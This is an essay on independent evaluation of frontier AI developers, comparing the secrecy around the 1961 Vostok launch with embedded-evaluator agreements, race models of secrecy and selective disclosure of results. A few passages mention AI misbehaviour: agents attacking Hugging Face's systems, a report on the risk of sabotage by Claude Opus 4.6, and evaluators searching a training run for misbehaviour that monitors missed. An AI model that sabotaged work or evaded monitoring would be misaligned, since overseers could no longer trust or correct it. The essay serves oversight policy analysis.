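Vostok had no independent evaluator. Its builders, the armed forces and the state commission in charge of the launch judged for themselves that the craft was ready. An outside engineer would have had good reason to question them, because only three of the seven test launches had succeeded. The last two were successes, but a craft that worked only 70% of the time would manage two good flights in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The planners knew the record and might have satisfied an outsider that they had fixed the faults, but nobody without a stake in the flight had the chance to question them before the Presidium made its decision on 3 April.

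The early announcement is a closer parallel to telling evaluators first than the secrecy is, because TASS told people who could act before anyone knew how the flight would end. A ship's captain who heard the news could have looked out for a cabin in the sea. But he couldn't have advised against the launch, since Gagarin was already in orbit, and TASS told the whole world at once instead of starting with the experts. The announcement was more like warning Hugging Face while agents were attacking its systems. Such a warning can limit the harm from a decision already made, but evaluators are supposed to influence the decision itself. To allow that, the Soviet authorities would have had to show someone the full test record weeks before the launch.

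### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), covers training processes as well as finished models and has evaluators report incidents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

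Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR. Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot, since nobody forced it to, but he too thinks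 it falls short of the pledge.

The main terms, with the American government's arrangement for comparison, are these:

| Arrangement | Access | Timing | Publication | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Continuing | METR publishes its findings | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four months | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
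| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can request redactions, and approves staff and further access |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Two assessments planned | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
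| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | As the work progresses | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| US government | The most capable models | Up to 30 days before release | Officials have refused to release information about the framework | Voluntary on paper |

None of these agreements appears to let a private evaluator stop a company from training, using or releasing a model, or to require the company to wait for the findings. Anthropic's promise not to veto means only that it won't suppress METR's conclusions.

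A developer's power to redact can greatly limit what evaluators publish. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right to remove any non-public information. METR had begun that assessment in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but not most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

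METR was at least free to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read the complete version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions on four criteria. Readers couldn't see the redacted material, but they had an outsider's opinion of the redactions.

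Under an additional restriction that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps an engineer's careless remark from being presented as fact, but it also means that if an engineer admits to a problem that left no other trace, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

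The most serious gap is in Transluce's agreement, under which its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. Outsiders know least about such models. The complete report will go to people with authority over the company, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The public will see only the findings about models it can already use.

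METR's work at OpenAI looks more promising in this respect. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it may find things that OpenAI had not thought to look for.

### What governments do with early access

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the American government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare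 (2026), a legal analysis website, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the result is a licensing system in practice.

That seems right, since a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will find it hard to decline a voluntary test. Licensing may be a reasonable way to deal with dangerous models, but applicants can usually find out what a licence requires. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders can't easily judge whether officials test for the right things.

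Unlike METR and Transluce, officials can compel a company to act, and they may know about threats that they can't discuss with a non-profit. But 30 days is short compared with METR's assessment at Anthropic, which staff worked on over 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. A window that opens a month before release also misses whatever the company has already done with the model internally.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

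In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

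The waiting period would give evaluators time to report their findings while those findings can still change what happens next, which the voluntary agreements don't seem to do. METR published its assessment 85 days after starting work, so a 90-day wait would have been just long enough and a 60-day wait too short. Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner and might need less time.

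David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means companies bending regulation to their own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable. A company the size of Anthropic can provide desks for six evaluators and pay people to answer their questions, which a start-up might struggle to do. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and one would expect the largest companies to agree if the rules suited them.

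But the proposals would also hurt Anthropic considerably. The company with the strongest model would reach the waiting period first, and its rivals could use those months to catch up. The government could block Anthropic's training as well as anyone else's. Whether the law protected the leaders would depend mostly on details, such as whether it exempted companies well behind the frontier and whether developers could choose their own evaluators. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine those details closely, but it doesn't show that outside evaluation is unnecessary.

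### Levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can mean that someone spent a week with a chatbot or a year inside a company. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which of four AI Assurance Levels an audit reached.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.

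At higher levels, auditors assume less and examine all relevant systems and procedures. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to change that.

METR's work at Anthropic probably gets partway to AAL-2, since its staff can look at internal systems directly. Transluce's six weeks seem closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI chooses most of the material and decides whether to grant requests for more. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a company determined to hide something, because even an evaluator with an employee's access can miss what the company hides from most of its employees.

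The scale is useful even if no company reaches the top level. A government might accept an AAL-1 audit for a model that writes advertisements but require a higher level for one that trains other models. Readers of a favourable report could also see how much of it relied on the company's own information.

### Capture, leaks and false reassurance

Gyges thinks METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because a bank can't ask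 its supervisor to leave.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, and METR has since said publicly that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. A fully captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer that, but an evaluator can be partly captured. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgement calls. METR deserves credit for admitting this, though readers still can't tell which judgements would otherwise have been harsher.

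METR's main weakness is probably its reliance on Anthropic for access, which donors can't provide. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could do much less of its most valuable work, and both organisations know it. Money is probably a smaller problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models. METR also reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. A legal right of access would therefore help more than another donation. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

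The number of staff is easier to fix. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. That may be enough to answer one well-defined question, but not to oversee a whole company.

Goodfire is a harder case. Its researchers study what happens inside models, and OpenAI's staff will be the main users of their findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that OpenAI reportedly tried to buy recently is not an obvious choice to reassure the public about OpenAI.

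Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, so that they stay independent. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if companies took its advice. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and stricter rules on independence would be inconvenient for those organisations too.

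A company may reasonably worry that evaluators will leak its secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later attackers, possibly the same ones, systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working in the developer's offices on its equipment, so that the secrets don't have to leave the building. They will still remember what they saw, and METR staff are working with two direct competitors. But companies already trust financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers with sensitive information under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues note. Adding six evaluators to the employees who can already see the same material probably increases the risk only slightly.

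The objection that outside evaluation can make weak checks look credible is harder to answer. A company can mention its independent evaluators in every announcement, and few customers will read far enough to learn that the evaluators saw a handful of models for six weeks. Gyges even writes that embedding METR at Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. There is little evidence of that motive, but the arrangement could weaken oversight without it, because a legislator who thinks METR is already doing the job may see less need for a law.

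Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating their limits plainly. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also states that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain its restrictions. These statements will help somewhat if journalists and officials read them. An evaluator could also decline to publish an overall verdict when it has seen too little to support one, although a company would then have less reason to invite it back.

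## Whether announcing a milestone speeds up rivals

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is also a reason not to announce a new ability at all, since rivals who hear of it may hurry to catch up and take fewer precautions. The worry is reasonable but hard to test, because a rival who speeds up after an announcement might have done so anyway.

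### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

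A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected utility is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore better for the laggard only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. This means the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, but takes almost none when it is barely ahead.

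Suppose the capabilities are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety then equals its lead. Two such numbers are on average 1/3 apart, so the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster averages 2/3.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε, which adds εs to its expected payoff. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects balance at s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the same two figures, and the paper concludes that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

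However, a company that keeps quiet about its progress still knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also work out this case, which is much closer to real secrecy. At enmity 1, each of two teams sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 67%. In this example, the chance of disaster is the same whether the teams publish their capabilities or hide them.

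With enmity at one half, the same formulas favour openness over secrecy:

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |

Secrecy can also lower the risk of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more relative to cutting corners. At enmity 1, the chance of disaster is then 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both teams' capabilities. So the model supports secrecy only under some conditions, and its most striking result depends on teams not knowing their own capability.

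The model also leaves out most of what an announcement does. In the model, each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't learn from a rival's result, hire more people or persuade investors to pay for more computers. No new teams join after hearing about the race. Everyone suffers equally from a disaster, only the winner can cause one, and the team with the best score always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. A team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each team is equally likely to win. If m is very large, the team with the higher score wins for certain, as in the earlier model. When teams learn about each other, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions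 drastically if they are close.

Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At that level, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as success becomes more predictable.

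It isn't obvious how decisive the AI race is. Progress has been fairly predictable, which suggests high decisiveness, but rivals have usually caught up quickly, which suggests that being slightly ahead hasn't yet mattered much. This could change if AI begins to do most of the research and a lead of a few months starts to compound.

Secrecy can also keep companies racing when they would rather stop. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, companies facing a high enough risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping another will give up first. A developer that wanted a mutual slowdown would at least have to let its rivals see whether it had stopped.

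### What each side knew in 1961

NASA ran its first human spaceflight programme, Project Mercury, largely in public. In February 1961 it named the three astronauts from whom it would choose the first to fly. Because a rocket had malfunctioned in January with a chimpanzee aboard, NASA added a test without a pilot on 24 March and postponed the first crewed flight until at least late April. Korolev therefore knew roughly which date he had to beat. Six days after the American test, he signed the memo proposing a launch between 10 and 20 April.

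Those dates fit both a race and the Soviet test programme. The last uncrewed craft had flown successfully on 25 March, so the engineers had little reason to wait much longer. NASA's openness can't explain why they were ready, though it may have made them hurry by a few days or weeks.

The Soviet Union gave NASA no such date. If it had, NASA might have skipped the extra test and launched Alan Shepard on 24 March. He would have been the first person in space, on a suborbital flight of about 15 minutes. NASA added the test even though its officials knew they might lose, having drafted their comments on a possible Soviet flight in September 1960. This weakens the argument that Soviet secrecy kept the American programme safer by giving NASA no deadline.

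The Vostok flight itself did little to speed up Mercury. On the morning of 12 April, NASA's head, James Webb, congratulated the Soviets on national television and promised that NASA would not rush the project. The next day, members of a House committee demanded to know why the Americans had lost the race to put a man in space. Shepard flew on 5 May, and there is little sign that NASA cut corners to launch him by then.

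Gagarin's flight did more to change the long-term goal. In late March, President Kennedy had put off a decision on paying for Apollo, the spacecraft meant to follow Mercury. On 20 April he asked Vice-President Johnson to find a space project the United States could win, and on 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had also collapsed in the week of his request to Johnson, so Gagarin's flight was not the only reason, but the change within two months is hard to explain without it.

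It matters here whether Kennedy was reacting to the flight or to the announcement. American intelligence was watching Vostok's television signal, so the White House would have known about Gagarin even if TASS had said nothing. But the flight was a political defeat largely because voters and foreign governments knew about it, and they would not have known without the announcement. A rival with good intelligence may learn little from a public announcement and still come under much more pressure to respond.

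Secrecy probably delayed the public reaction until the flight and made it stronger afterwards. Siddiqi (in Andrews and Siddiqi) writes that the Soviet programme seemed capable of anything in the early 1960s because so much was secret. Outsiders who don't know a rival's limits can't easily tell whether a success is a one-off or the first of many.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar effect in the missile race. Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He kept the real numbers secret, so the American air force had no good way to check. It privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40, learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might not have built so many missiles if the Soviets had credibly revealed what they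 had.

That may be true of the first 40. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, and it built nearly all of these after learning that it was ahead. False beliefs about Soviet strength can't explain most of the build-up, unless the plans had become too hard to cancel by then.

What the Americans knew about Soviet rockets also influenced the Moon decision. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson in late April that the United States had an excellent chance of getting there first. He estimated from the weights the Soviets had already lifted that a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as theirs, so both countries would have to start almost from scratch. TASS had published Vostok's weight on the day of the flight. Figures like these helped American engineers choose a goal they could reach first, even though secrecy about Soviet plans alarmed the American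 public.

Kennedy publicly set the goal of a Moon landing and gave a deadline, but the Soviet leadership did not formally commit to landing a cosmonaut there until August 1964, more than three years later. A rival may not believe an announcement, or may have other things to spend its money on.

### The rumour about Navier–Stokes

AI developers mostly learn from a rival's short announcement that a result is possible, which makes them less likely to waste their effort pursuing it. If the rival publishes a paper with code, they also learn how to achieve the result, which saves them much of the effort.

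The clearest recent case of a company acting on news of a result without its details involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. By 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they had found a flow that breaks down and had a proof.

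The rumour was wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had settled a related problem, about frictionless fluids, with help from several AI models. They had a computer-checked proof by 22 August but were holding it back until they had a readable write-up. A garbled version got out while they were, in effect, waiting until the work was complete.

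The rumour clearly affected when OpenAI started, since the company says so, but OpenAI also cites its new model's sudden improvement in mathematics. That model, which later wrote the October manuscripts, was then only days into its training. OpenAI would probably have tried Navier–Stokes within a few weeks even without the rumour. It also made its biggest commitment, moving agents off the other Millennium problems, only after about 100 agents had solved a version of the frictionless problem in roughly 50 hours. The rumour may therefore have sped OpenAI up by weeks, but a gain of years is unlikely.

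Some information about the method may also have spread. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and alleges that it turned to "forcing" after becoming aware of his work. Forcing means applying an outside force to the fluid, an often neglected part of the official problem. If he is right, even a hint about where to look was valuable. OpenAI replies that it gave every version of the problem to separate groups of agents and saw none of the pair's work before they released it. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that researchers now have to wonder whether it is safe to use a laboratory's tools on unpublished discoveries.

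Much of the method was already available in public papers. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a breakdown by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. By 2023 they had made this work for frictionless fluids, though only with a messy outside force. The rumour mostly gave OpenAI a reason to spend several million dollars on the problem that week.

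Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried as well. When they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they released three papers just before midnight on 7 September, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised that one of them could "only be described as AI slop". The race models predict roughly this behaviour when two rivals find out that they are close. Here the hurry only made the work somewhat harder to read, because a computer had already checked the proof.

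### How a published method spreads

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is a case in which outsiders got the method too. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations when n is large. By 1990 mathematicians had proved that ω was at most 2.3755, and more than three decades of further work lowered that limit only to 2.371177. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 2.25, an improvement about 28 times as large as the one made over those decades.

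By 30 October, Pass (2026) had proved the same bound in a different way in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. He constructed a faster method, whereas OpenAI had proved only that one exists. He started from a lemma in OpenAI's paper that gets three polynomial products from one multiplication. His generalisation multiplies several polynomials by the same polynomial A. Instead of multiplying each separately, he multiplies A by the differences between neighbouring polynomials, each shifted by one place. When he adds up the results, nearly everything in the middle cancels and leaves a gap, into which he fits part of one more product. This gives c + 2 products from c multiplications, and repeating the process in many variables brings the exponent as close to 9/4 as he likes. The method has no practical use because it would be faster only for impossibly large matrices.

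OpenAI proved the result for complex numbers. Within weeks, other researchers extended it to every number system in which division works, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026). The first paper also proves that the same ingredients can't give a better bound. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's October release for tools that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

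These mathematicians had OpenAI's argument in front of them, so their speed is little evidence of what they could have done knowing only that ω was at most 9/4. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives some reason to think that the news alone would have helped. It shows that the central step of OpenAI's argument amounts to a lopsided use of a technique that Volker Strassen introduced in 1987. Specialists had long known of a tempting but invalid argument that would have brought the exponent below 2.322, and had never settled whether its conclusion was true anyway. OpenAI's method shows that it is. A specialist who heard only that somebody had got well below 2.322 might have gone back to that argument, but repairing it could still have taken years.

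Academics who re-prove a theorem are also not OpenAI's competitors, and nobody could sell this theorem. A commercial method might spread faster because companies would spend more on copying it, or more slowly because those that had copied it would keep the method secret.

Reasoning models are closer to what developers worry about. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained this ability with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time to work on each problem. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and didn't publish the details of its training method, so rivals learned that the approach worked and, roughly, how. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Google followed in December.

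On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published a full model, R1, and a paper describing how it had trained it. Within a week, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30 of computing. Rivals took weeks or months to follow a hint but only days to follow a full description. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the Berkeley group reproduced the effect on one simple number game, while DeepSeek had matched a frontier model.

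It is also unclear how much o1's release helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing. It was probably already working on something similar, and o1's release may have led it to put more people and computers on the project. Finding out would require DeepSeek's internal plans from before and after 12 September, which are not public.

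Google DeepMind seems to believe that published methods help its rivals. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. This is good evidence of what the company's managers feared, but it doesn't show that the delay worked. If a competitor can build a comparable model about four months after getting a hint, as DeepSeek did, delaying a paper for six months gives little protection once rivals can tell from a product that the method exists. The delay protects more if the company also keeps quiet about the result.

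### Safety warnings as news of progress

The same difficulty arises when a developer announces a danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has firm evidence that its system is dangerous and can warn the public. If it does, defenders repair their software. But a rival also infers that the laboratory is probably ahead, because more advanced projects find dangerous abilities more often. The rival now knows that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that it may gain more from catching up.

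A public warning can prompt a rival to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they publish evidence of danger less often. In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings, but on balance the warnings still lower the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points.

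In Ding's example, if laboratories can also report to defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large, even though a confidential report protects fewer people. Ding chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. He also assumes that the rival never learns of a confidential report, which is optimistic because rumours about a proof can spread between companies in days.

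Ding also finds that a laboratory that warns only to avoid a shared accident will warn only when the benefit outweighs the extra risk from its rival. If the laboratory also gains something else from the warning, such as publicity or a subsidy, it may warn even when the extra risk is greater, and a large enough reward makes public warnings increase the risk overall. Anthropic may have gained in this way from announcing Mythos Preview. A week later, OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February, and giving more defenders access does not show that OpenAI rushed to build a stronger model.

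Ding concludes that we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. He suggests comparing what a rival does after a warning with its existing plans for computing and deployment. Outsiders don't have those plans, but an evaluator inside the company might see them. If, in the week after a competitor's announcement, the company moved a training run from September to June, that would be much better evidence than the order in which two products appeared.

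## Whether outsiders can trust a record the developer has chosen

An evaluator inside a company might see its plans, but everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes. That record can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the company can disclose selectively, publishing favourable results while leaving out failures or the number of attempts.

Suppose a model passes a safety test only half the time. A company that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), and it can truthfully announce that the model passed. An engineer who makes a small change after each failure and stops at the first pass might produce the same record in good faith. Claims about ability have the same problem, so it helps to know that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get results on 372.

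### The Vostok test flights

The Soviet authorities announced five uncrewed test flights before Gagarin's. Three fully succeeded, with the craft reaching orbit and bringing its dogs back alive, so the public success rate was 60%. But the engineers had launched seven craft, and TASS did not announce the other two launches. On 28 July 1960 a rocket failed shortly after launch and both dogs aboard died, and on 22 December another rocket failed before its craft reached orbit. Including these two failures, the success rate was 43%.

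Neither percentage was a good guide to Gagarin's chances, because there were so few flights. For three successes in seven flights, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 82%. The omission was more misleading about what could go wrong. Both unannounced craft were lost on the way up, so anyone with only the public record would have thought that the rocket always worked and that all the danger lay in the return. The December failure was in the rocket's last stage, the part that Korolev feared would cut out early and drop Gagarin into the sea off Cape Horn. TASS also numbered the announced flights consecutively, so there was no gap to make anyone suspicious.

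The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In their memo of 30 March 1961, Ustinov, Korolev and the other officials counted more than three of the flights as satisfactory. This wasn't necessarily dishonest. The first Korabl-Sputnik, for example, had no heat shield and was never meant to come back intact, and its equipment worked in orbit for days before it turned the wrong way. These are some of the definitions an official could have chosen:

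| What counts as a success | Announced flights | All launches |
|---|---|---|
| The craft reached orbit | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| The craft reached orbit and returned safely | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| The dogs aboard survived | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The final design, Vostok-3A, returned safely | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The dogs launched on 22 December survived when their cabin came down in Siberia. The authorities kept quiet about that launch, which also hid some evidence that a cabin could survive a rocket failure.

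All of these definitions are defensible, so someone who picks one after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want. An optimist could have told the Central Committee that the final design had never failed, while a pessimist could have said that most of the launches had gone wrong. The Committee's members could at least ask for the full list of launches and count the failures themselves, but Soviet citizens and foreign governments could not.

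### What stayed secret after Gagarin landed

Gagarin's flight went less smoothly than the public heard. In The Space Review's *Declassified documents offer a new perspective on Yuri Gagarin's flight*, Siddiqi describes a five-page top-secret summary that the designers wrote for the Soviet leadership on 9 May 1961, which he found in a Moscow archive more than fifty years later. The designers had detected at least 70 anomalies in the instruments while preparing the two dog flights of March 1961 and building Gagarin's craft.

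That figure is hard to interpret. The craft had more than 6,000 transistors and about 800 relays and switches, and engineers test equipment before a launch to find faults. The figure would be much more alarming if they had left most of the 70 faults unrepaired, but we can't tell that from the number alone. Siddiqi blames haste and poor factory work more than the design, which he considers excellent because it survived so many faults.

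The most dangerous fault during the flight may have been an orbit that was too high. The rocket's last stage fired for too long, and Gagarin's craft climbed to 327 kilometres instead of the planned 230. Siddiqi writes that if the braking engine had failed, the craft would have taken about 30 days to fall out of this orbit, instead of about a week from the planned one. Gagarin had supplies for ten days, so in that case an announcement meant partly to help rescuers could not have saved him.

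TASS published a high point of 302 kilometres that morning, which was somewhat too low but a reasonable early estimate, and much closer to the real orbit than to the planned one. Readers still couldn't tell that something had gone wrong, because nobody had told them the planned orbit. Gagarin didn't know either. In *Top Secret Report of Major Yuri Gagarin* (1961), his account to the state commission the next day, he recalled hearing by radio near Cape Horn that his orbit was the proper one. The controllers may have wanted to keep him calm, or the person at the microphone may not have known.

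The return was also more dangerous than it appeared. The cabin should have separated from the equipment module within seconds after the braking engine shut down, but the two stayed together for about ten minutes while the craft spun. The equipment module had no heat shield, and pieces of it could have struck the cabin as both entered the atmosphere. Gagarin reported by radio that the two had not separated, but he also sent "everything normal" in Morse code because he expected to land safely and didn't want to cause a fuss. Anyone who later saw only the Morse message would have got the wrong impression from an honest statement by the best possible witness.

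Even the secret documents don't fully agree. The *Preliminary Report on the Results of the Launch of the Third Vostok-3a* (1961), which Korolev and two colleagues signed on 3 May, puts the spin at up to six degrees per second, while Gagarin had estimated at least 30. It has no comments on the air conditioning, but six days later the designers told the leadership that the system had not fully met its requirements. The engineers may have learned more after the preliminary report, but an outsider who obtained only that report would have missed the air-conditioning problem.

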